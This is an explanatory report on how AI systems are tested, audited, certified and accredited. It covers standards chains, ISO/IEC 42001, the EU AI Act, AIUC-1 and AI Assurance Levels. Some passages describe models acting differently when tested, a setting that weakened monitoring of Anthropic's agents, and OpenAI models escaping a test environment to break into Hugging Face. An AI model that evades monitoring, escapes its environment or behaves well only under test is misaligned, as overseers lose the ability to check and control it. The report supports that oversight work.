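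## Standards, certification and accreditation

If an employer asks one firm to test two chatbots, it can compare the results, but another employer has to arrange its own test. Buyers in older industries seldom have to. A British importer of bottled water can rely on a laboratory in Chile that it has never visited, because several organisations check the laboratory's work and one another's.

### The chain in older industries

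Suppose the importer wants to know how much lead the water contains. A law sets the limit, and a published standard gives the method for measuring lead. The laboratory follows the method and reports a figure. Chile's accreditation body has already assessed the laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. That standard covers staff competence, equipment calibration and how a laboratory works out the uncertainty of its results.

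Some buyers want a certificate as well as a test result. A certification body then reviews the evidence and decides whether the product, or the factory's management system, meets a standard. Accreditation bodies assess certifiers too, using ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for those that certify management systems.

The importer still has to trust Chile's accreditation body. Accreditation bodies establish this trust by inspecting each other. A team from other countries visits the body, reads its files and watches its assessors at work. Bodies that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up an arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum set up one for certifiers. Regulators don't have to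 accept foreign results, because only the accreditation bodies have signed.

All of this depends on starting with a specific standard. If bottlers could choose which metals to measure, nobody could compare the results from accredited laboratories in both countries, even if the laboratories did flawless work.

### How proficiency testing exposes a bad laboratory

A laboratory can have qualified staff and calibrated equipment and still get wrong answers. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories without telling them what it contains. Each laboratory reports its result, and the organiser usually converts it to a score:

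z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / allowed standard deviation.

Organisers generally treat a score between −2 and 2 as satisfactory. A laboratory that scores 3 or more in either direction should find out what went wrong. Suppose the accepted value for a water sample is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and the allowed standard deviation is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.4 scores 0.8, and one that reports 11.8 scores 3.6. Without the exercise, an importer who used the second laboratory might have mistaken its error for extra lead in the water.

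An organiser could do the same for AI testing firms by sending each one 2,000 recorded chatbot answers to mark. This example uses the lenient and strict judge models from the previous section and allows a standard deviation of one percentage point. The organiser sends one batch in which 5% of the answers are bad and another in which 20% are.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failure rate, 5% batch | 4.45% | 9.5% |
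| Score | −0.55 | 4.5 |
| Reported failure rate, 20% batch | 14.8% | 23% |
| Score | −5.2 | 3.0 |

The firm with the lenient judge does well on the batch with a 5% failure rate, and its leniency shows only on the batch with a 20% failure rate, so an organiser needs batches with different failure rates.

Having firms mark the same recorded answers tests only their marking. The organiser could also give every firm access to the same chatbot and let each run its usual test. If the firms agreed about the recorded answers but not about the chatbot, the disagreement would come from their questions, settings or tools.

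Proficiency testing is harder to run with an AI system than with a bottle of water. The organiser would have to prevent updates to the chatbot while participants tested it, and would need an accepted value to compare their results with. Chemists can add a known amount of lead to clean water, and an AI organiser could similarly build a screening tool that takes five points off every woman's score. Some organisers use the participants' average instead, but that could mislead if most firms used the same judge model and it missed certain faults. Government AI institutes have run joint exercises that resembled proficiency testing, but they did so to improve their methods rather than to grade each other.

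### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, follows the older chain more closely than any other AI certificate. The certificate covers a firm's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work.

A screening vendor that wanted the certificate would first decide which parts of its business and which AI systems to include. Its senior managers would write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The vendor would then assess the risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It would also have to monitor its performance, carry out internal audits, have managers review the results and correct any faults. An annex lists 38 controls, on topics such as data quality, records of system use and relations with suppliers. The vendor would write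 a statement of applicability to record which controls it applies and justify leaving out the others.

A certification body audits the vendor's management system in two stages, checking first that the vendor is ready and then that the system works in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one surveillance audit a year. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body from certifying a management system it recently helped design.

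ISO and IEC wrote these audit rules for management systems of every kind, so an auditor could meet them while knowing little about AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers working with ISO/IEC 42001. Their audit teams must understand AI technology, its risks and its effects on people, and the standard sets rules for calculating how long an audit should take. Without these requirements, two certifiers might issue the same certificate even if one sent a specialist for eight days and the other sent a generalist for two.

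#### How far the accreditors have got

The American accreditor ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. In Britain, UKAS reported in September 2025 that seven certification bodies were close to completing accreditation and 12 more had applications under way. The seven included BSI's certification arm and the American firm Schellman. UKAS assessors were watching candidates carry out audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

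These efforts cover certifiers of management systems. DSIT found that there were also some certifications of people's competence in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. It preferred to start by building a profession, because it thought the market was not yet ready for wider use of accreditation or for certifying assurance processes.

### Why two certified vendors can differ

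Suppose both screening vendors hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from accredited certifiers. Vendor 1 aims for an impact ratio of at least 0.90, tests every month and withdraws any version that falls short. Vendor 2 aims for 0.70 and tests once a year. If each follows its policy and can justify it, both can keep their certificates. An auditor should object if vendor 2's risk assessment ignores discrimination, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio.

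Differences in scope can be larger. Vendor 2's certificate might cover a customer support product but not the screening tool the employer wants to buy. The certificate would still be genuine, and the vendor could feature it prominently in its sales material. An employer can check what the certificate covers by reading the scope statement and asking for the statement of applicability.

Unlike a single test, the certificate gives the employer evidence that someone at the vendor has the job of testing the next version.

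### Testing the product

To compare the tools themselves, the employer would need an assessment of the product, such as BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service. BSI examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify independently that it performs as intended. To make the work consistent and repeatable, BSI draws on technical standards, including ISO/IEC TR 24027 for measuring bias. DSIT suggests that certification against this document could one day show that an assurance provider's audits are consistent.

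ISO/IEC technical reports, labelled "TR", describe methods but set no requirements. Before certifying anything against one, a certifier would need a version with requirements that an auditor could mark as met or unmet.

Other ISO/IEC documents cover measurement in more detail. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers measuring the performance of models that sort things into classes, such as "interview" and "reject". Two laboratories that apply it to the same model and data should be able to calculate the same error rates, but someone would still have to choose the data and the acceptable error rate. A newer series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers the testing of AI systems more generally.

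### Who needs an outside assessor under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies conformity assessment to individual systems. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the developer (the "provider", in the Act's terms) must establish that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security, among others. Some developers can do this assessment themselves, while others need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

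| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI for recruitment, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's list | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the rules for that product |

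For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body.

A tool that screens job applicants is a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, but its vendor can assess it alone. The vendor checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. An employer could easily take the mark to mean that an outside laboratory had tested the tool for bias. A chatbot that only answers applicants' questions would probably not be high-risk, though it would have to make clear that it is an AI system.

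The Act also has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the screening tool. A company that changes such a model enough can take on some of these duties, but Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that it is unclear how large the change has to be.

#### Harmonised standards and deadlines

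The EU AI Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption. That international standard addresses an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

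The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft to go out for public comment, prEN 18286, covers quality management.

The delay has also pushed back the law's deadlines. The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The vendor of the screening tool gets 16 more months, during which employers go without even its self-assessment. Makers of biometric systems have the most direct interest in the standards, because they can't choose self-assessment until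 they have standards or substitute specifications to apply.

### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, jointly launched a different combination of management and product assessment. It pairs a SOC 2 examination of the vendor's controls with certification of an agent against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

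#### What a reader learns from the attestation

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a firm's controls against criteria for security and, if the firm chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, usually several months.

A certificate typically has a name, a standard, a scope and an expiry date. A Type 2 report is much longer and contains the vendor's description of its system, the accountant's opinion, each control the accountant tested, how they tested it and what they found. Suppose the screening vendor promises to remove former employees' access to applicants' data within a day. The accountant checks 25 departures and finds two people who kept their access for a week. The report lists this as an exception even if the overall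 opinion is favourable, and the employer can decide whether it matters. A certifier might find the same lapse, have the vendor correct it and issue a certificate that doesn't mention it.

The report also lists controls the customer has to operate. It may leave out the controls of a supplier, such as the language model's provider, but it has to disclose the omission. Vendors usually give these reports only to customers and others who need them, so the employer may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

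Accountants also have a stake in who evaluates AI. *A new frontier*, published in the profession's own *Journal of Accountancy*, argues that accountants are well placed to do this work because a strict licensing system enforces their independence and objectivity. But a licence doesn't show that an accountant can test a language model. A SOC 2 opinion covers controls, so an employer couldn't use it to find out whether women and men pass the screening at similar rates.

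#### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC-1 certification applies to a particular AI agent. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An auditor reviews the controls once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

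KPMG announced in August 2026 that it had become the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification (KPMG, 2026). The certificate covers only one product, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests. A customer using another KPMG agent can't rely on the certificate, and the number of tests doesn't show how many the product failed.

The quarterly tests suit products that change often. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest test results. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, so two vendors with certificates from different quarters may have met different requirements. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that the AICPA is consulting on new criteria until 15 January 2027, so the SOC 2 half of the package may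 change too.

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor again sets the scope, choosing which agent to put forward and which tools and data to include. Zeltser also warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone.

AIUC-1 differs most from the older chain in its division of roles. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) adds that AIUC's staff help customers find and fix gaps before the tests begin. Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved, presents this help as part of an efficient process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could not help build a management system and then certify it.

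AIUC leaves the audit to a separate firm. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused harm. Zeltser accepts an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested the agent's controls, and recommends checking for ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

### What researchers call an audit

Standards writers will find many approaches to auditing AI in the research, but no agreed one. Davis and colleagues reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and how the system fits its surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, in which they found more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from robustness to trust. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18.

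Davis and colleagues use aviation as their model for audits. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and they attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration. Boeing had changed the flight-control software without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. They draw three conditions for an audit from aviation: the auditor is an independent outsider, follows a standard or certification framework, and tests the system as a whole for system-level faults.

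The 58 documents met the last condition largely because the researchers had selected them for it. Over half did not specify an auditor role, and most divided responsibility among several people, such as developers, doctors and users. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Most (65.5%) proposed or outlined an audit instead of applying an existing method.

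Even documents about whole systems often measured only the model. One was presented as an audit of systems for detecting skin cancer but reported how accurately the models classified images. The three qualities specific to integration were compatibility between parts, completeness, and clear authority over decisions, and each appeared in at most about a tenth of the documents.

For the screening tool, an integration audit might check whether CVs lose information when the software converts them to text, whether recruiters override bad recommendations, and whether a supplier's update to the language model changes the scores. An auditor needs the supplier's cooperation for some of these checks, but only about a quarter of the documents described any participation by outside vendors.

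The review probably makes practice look less settled than it is. Its search ended in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. It also excluded ISO and IEEE standards and drew mainly on academic databases, where proposals are more common than commercial audit reports. Its figures are better evidence of disagreement among researchers than of what certifiers do.

### Whether to set standards early

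This disagreement can be an argument for acting soon, because as long as every auditor uses a different method, each buyer has to work out what each report means. DSIT expects that certifying assurance processes would make services more consistent, let customers know what they are buying and help British firms sell abroad. An imperfect common method would at least have known faults that readers could allow for.

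DSIT also warns that certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". If a standards body had required the four-fifths rule for every hiring tool, vendors would have had a reason to meet that ratio and little reason to report error rates. A certified method is also hard to change, because a firm that improves its test may have to go through certification again. DSIT cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A chatbot vendor might replace its language model more than once in that time. AIUC's quarterly updates avoid this problem but make older and newer certificates harder to compare.

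The danger of false consensus is greatest for thresholds and choices of metric, where people disagree about what is fair, and smaller for definitions and records. Few auditors would object to a standard requiring every certificate to name the product and version it covers. That requirement alone would have revealed that vendor 2's certificate covered the wrong product.

Chemists can check for consensus on a test method before standardizing it by running a collaborative trial, in which many laboratories apply the method to identical samples. AOAC International, which publishes official methods of chemical analysis, generally wants valid results from at least eight laboratories before it adopts a method for measuring quantities. If the laboratories disagree too much, the method needs more work. The comparison between Singapore's and South Korea's institutes was a trial of this kind with two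 laboratories. A standards committee could take the large gap in one agent's results as a sign that the shared instructions were still not specific enough.

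## How an audit's scope, access and level of confidence are set

Suppose both screening vendors show the employer an audit report, and neither auditor found unfair treatment of women. Vendor 1's auditor read the vendor's policies and tried 200 invented CVs on the public demo. Vendor 2's auditor ran 2,000 past applications through the version that customers use, repeated some of the vendor's internal tests, read its records and interviewed its engineers.

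Vendor 1's report is less reliable than vendor 2's, even if the two conclusions use the same words. The demonstration version may differ from the one on sale. If vendor 1 ran ten bias tests and wrote up only the best two, its auditor had no way of knowing about the other eight. Vendor 2's auditor might have found such results in the records or heard about them from an engineer.

An auditor who finds nothing wrong has ruled out only the problems they could have detected. What they can detect depends on what the audit covers, what the firm lets them examine, how long they have, and how much they accept without checking.

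### How scope can mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, which means judging a whole AI company by one part of it. A leading developer runs many models at once, so an auditor may approve the main product and never see a riskier version made for one customer. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when an AI agent breaks the request into small steps. The company may protect its public product well but leave the computers that store its models exposed to thieves.

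They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The employer needs a narrower audit that covers one tool and how the vendor runs it.

### What each kind of access supports

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens in between, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal calculations. An auditor may also need documents, records and conversations with staff.

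| Access | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Policies and other documents | Whether the firm has written procedures and whether they are consistent, but not whether staff follow them |
| The public product | How it behaved in ordinary use, but not what the model would do without its safety filters |
| Black-box access to chosen versions | How each version behaved on the inputs tried, with filters on or off |
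| Grey-box access | How likely rare answers are, and what the model can do after someone has retrained it |
| White-box access | Whether there are signs of abilities or behaviour that inputs and outputs don't reveal |
| Internal records, tests and staff | Whether the firm does what its policies require, and whether it left out unfavourable results |

Deeper access to the model doesn't always help an auditor. Black-box access is enough to calculate an impact ratio for the screening tool, provided that the auditor has the right version and suitable applications. To find out whether the vendor retests the tool after every update, the auditor needs to see the test records and talk to the people who run the tests, because even white-box access to the model wouldn't help with that.

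Grey-box access helps testers detect rare events. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a particular yes-or-no question incorrectly. A tester who sees only the answers would have to ask the question about 1,000 times, on average, before the mistake appeared. A tester who can see the model's probabilities could read off the 0.1% after asking once.

The case for white-box access is strongest if a model might behave differently during a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models and would benefit from more access, argues that a deceptive model could recognise a test, behave well, and act differently in use. Researchers have altered the internal calculations of openly available models and found harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts had not revealed. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors write that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access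 on a company's closed model.

Time limits what an auditor can do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of a model's most serious risks. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In a week, testers can run tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

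### Why firms refuse access

Firms refuse some requests to protect trade secrets. An outsider who sees enough of a model's output probabilities can work out details of its design, and an auditor who works for several competitors may carry know-how from one to another. Firms refuse other requests for security reasons, because a description of a safety filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. Privacy law may also prevent a firm from handing over personal data, such as the CVs in the screening vendor's records.

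Firms also have self-interested reasons to limit audits. Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that an auditor may find something embarrassing or legally damaging. For example, an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Audits also take time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. If audits are voluntary, a firm that agrees to one takes on risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

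Auditors have secrets of their own, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that access arrangements must protect both sides' secrets.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer loads its model and the auditor loads the test questions. The enclave runs the test without giving the model to the auditor or showing the questions to the developer, and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

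Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Such privacy tools must become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for the largest models. They also work best for tests that both sides can specify in advance, and are less suited to investigations in which one answer leads to the next question.

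#### On-site review

An auditor can instead work at the firm's offices, on its computers, and leave without copies of sensitive material, as bank supervisors already do. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must provide a lockable office and workstations, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. For AI companies, Charnock, Williams and their co-authors also suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can join a competitor.

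METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such review of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. They found that changing one software setting could make an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

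METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had planned to stay for two. They had too little time to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved.

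#### Agreed information lists

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so each auditor has to negotiate. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors propose three standard packages, called Access Levels, to make this easier. The basic package combines black-box access with information such as the model's standing instructions, the tools it can use and a list of its safety measures. The middle package adds grey-box access and a description of how the firm ran its own tests. The fullest package adds white-box access and complete internal test reports.

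A list also lets the auditor name in the report any item that a vendor withholds, such as internal test results. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants also have to tell readers how much work supports a conclusion, and they do this with two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the accountant mainly questions managers and checks whether the figures are plausible, then gives a negative conclusion that nothing came to their attention to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion that the statement is right, for example by tracing a sample of entries back to invoices and bank records.

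Suppose vendor 2 claims that it tested all 12 of last year's releases for bias. An accountant giving limited assurance might interview the head of testing and count 12 test reports. One giving reasonable assurance might take the list of releases from the software's own records, match each release to its test data and repeat a few of the tests. These checks could reveal that two of the reports were copies of earlier ones, submitted for releases that nobody had tested.

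Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues note that the public has long expected financial audits to prove there was no fraud, which is more than auditors undertake to do. Deliberate deception is harder to find than an honest mistake, because a deceiver can prepare the evidence the auditor will ask for.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues built this distinction between error and deception into their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scale grades how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can support.

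| Level | Time | Access | Scope | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor can largely rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, and some internal information | One system | The company's statements are true | Obvious gaps in safety measures, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal |
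| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | One or more systems and wider company practice | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | The whole company | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
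| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, unannounced inspections | The whole company, including its hardware | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. They would also check that the model they tested was the one the company had released.

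In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and said AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in the methods. They estimated, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

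The names can confuse readers who know accounting, because "limited" appears on both scales but "reasonable" is not one of the four AALs. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards.

### Would two audits at the same level be comparable?

Suppose two developers each have a favourable AAL-2 report. One auditor checked whether criminals could misuse the developer's models, using the developer's own policy as the criterion. The other checked how well the developer protects its models from theft, using an industry standard. The auditors may have worked equally hard, but a customer couldn't use the reports to decide which developer is safer.

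The levels can't solve this because they don't set the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use criteria fixed in advance, but say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for leading AI models. They also call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches. Auditors would have to decide how many interviews or log samples are enough for AAL-2, and could reach different answers.

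Real audits may not fit one level either. METR's review at Anthropic lasted three weeks, which suggests AAL-1. But METR tested a live internal system, which goes well beyond AAL-1's access to a model through an online interface, and it covered only part of that system. Reporting time, access and scope separately would be more informative than giving a single number. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors do this for model access, information and time.

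Even the terms for access need definitions, because papers use them differently. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as black-box and include logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors class logits as grey-box. Two auditors could therefore both report black-box access when only one had seen the logits.

A buyer might also mistake a higher assurance level for a better result. The level indicates how reliable the auditor's conclusion is, and an AAL-3 audit could conclude that a company's safety measures are poor.

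The levels therefore mainly indicate an audit's depth. They are still useful when two audits apply the same criterion to the same kind of system, because a reader can give more weight to a clean AAL-2 report than to a clean AAL-1 report. Brundage and colleagues also recommend measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would provide a better basis for treating two AAL-2 reports as equivalent.

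#### Criticism of auditing from the inside

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar commitment. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports objections to Amodei's plan that are also relevant to the AALs, in which longer and deeper involvement counts as a source of confidence.

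Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He argues that an auditor with a million documents may achieve no more than one with none, and that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls having auditors work alongside a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She and Chiodo both worry that such auditors will become reluctant to criticise the company.

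This is a serious problem for AAL-3, which requires a multi-year engagement. Brundage and colleagues would use several auditors at that level, under stricter independence rules and outside supervision. Rotating individual auditors might also help, though each new one would have to learn the company's systems.

Krywko also describes tests by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. An auditor using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

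The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. This could happen if customers took a high assurance level on a narrow audit as approval of the whole company.

### A prototype for everyday AI systems

Few screening vendors could afford even an AAL-1 audit. Kim and colleagues designed a process that could suit more ordinary systems. It has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a scoring guide and a report template. The roles range from the firm's leaders to the people the system affects, and the questions cover each stage from the first idea to monitoring after release.

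The assessor interviews people in each role and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses the scoring guide to rate both the firm's process and its results on each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, the assessor rates how carefully the team considered whether the system fits the way the organisation already works, and separately rates how well it fits.

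The topics count equally towards one of four final grades:

- The assessor did not have enough access to judge the system.
- The assessor had enough access, and the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
- The system meets basic expectations, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

The grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it stops a vendor from getting a favourable report by refusing to share evidence. The equal weights have the same weakness as an average score, because excellent paperwork could make up for a low impact ratio.

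#### What the trials found

Two members of the research team tried the process on two systems. One was a large company's tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the document tool and seven about the housing tool.

The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model could have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it would work. The team hadn't consulted the tool's intended users enough, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Staff had left both projects and taken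 knowledge with them, which is a reason to start an assessment early.

Kim and colleagues also presented the process to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Most found it thorough and thought that professionals could learn it easily. But some expected assessors to reach different judgements, one found the process too general, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance.

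The trials tested only part of the process, because the researchers collected no data, model results or documents. The trials showed that interviews can find problems, but not that an assessor can combine interviews with technical evidence to reach a reliable grade. The researchers had also used the document tool to develop the scoring guide, so that tool was not an independent test of the guide. To find out whether the grades are comparable, two teams would have to assess the same system separately.

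### When a conclusion expires

An audit's conclusion can go out of date when the developer updates the model, rewrites its instructions, relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. It can also go out of date when the system stays the same but its surroundings change.

Suppose vendor 2's tool gives each applicant a score, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. At that cut-off, 45% of women and 50% of men pass, an impact ratio of 0.90. The next year the employer has fewer vacancies and raises the cut-off to 75. Only 12% of women and 20% of men then pass, so the ratio falls to 0.60 and the earlier finding no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

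An expiry date alone can't keep an audit's conclusion from going out of date, because the system may change well before then. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to lapse, or drop to a lower level, when one of its stated conditions changes significantly, such as the model version or the safety settings. Readers then depend on the firm to report changes, unless the auditor monitors the system. A report could expire on a fixed date or after such a change, whichever comes first.

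Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. A finding about who can stop a release may hold for a year, so Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing management once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors want continuous assessment of how leading developers use AI internally, with a public report at least every quarter. AIUC-1's quarterly retests take a similar approach to individual agents.

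It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to invalidate an audit, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on where to set that threshold for AI. If every small correction invalidated the audit, a report on a frequently updated product would expire within a week. But if vendors decided for themselves, they could call almost any update minor. For the screening tool, the contract could list changes that always require a new test, such as a different language model, a new cut-off or a new kind of job.

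### What a comparable report contains

If the employer asked each auditor to fill in the same eight entries, the two reports from the start of this section might contain the following.

| Entry | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Public demonstration, version unknown | Version 4.2, as sold, with a cut-off of 60 |
| Criteria | The vendor's fairness policy, which has no threshold | Impact ratio by sex of at least 0.90; bias test for every release |
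| Exclusions | Not stated | Ethnicity, disability and the supplier's language model on its own |
| Access | Policies and the public demonstration | Product on sale, internal tests, records and staff |
| Methods | 200 invented CVs | 2,000 past applications, half from women; repeated internal tests; interviews |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | 95% range for the ratio: 0.83 to 1.09 |
| Findings | No unfair treatment found | Ratio of 0.95 (28.5% of women and 30% of men passed); two of 12 releases not tested |
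| Expiry | Not stated | 30 June 2027, or any change of model, cut-off or kind of job |

The employer still can't tell which tool is fairer, but it now knows what to ask vendor 1 for. It also learns that although vendor 2's ratio of 0.95 is above the threshold, the range extends below 0.90, so the tool's true ratio could be too low. Vendor 2 also failed to test two releases, which the original conclusion didn't mention.

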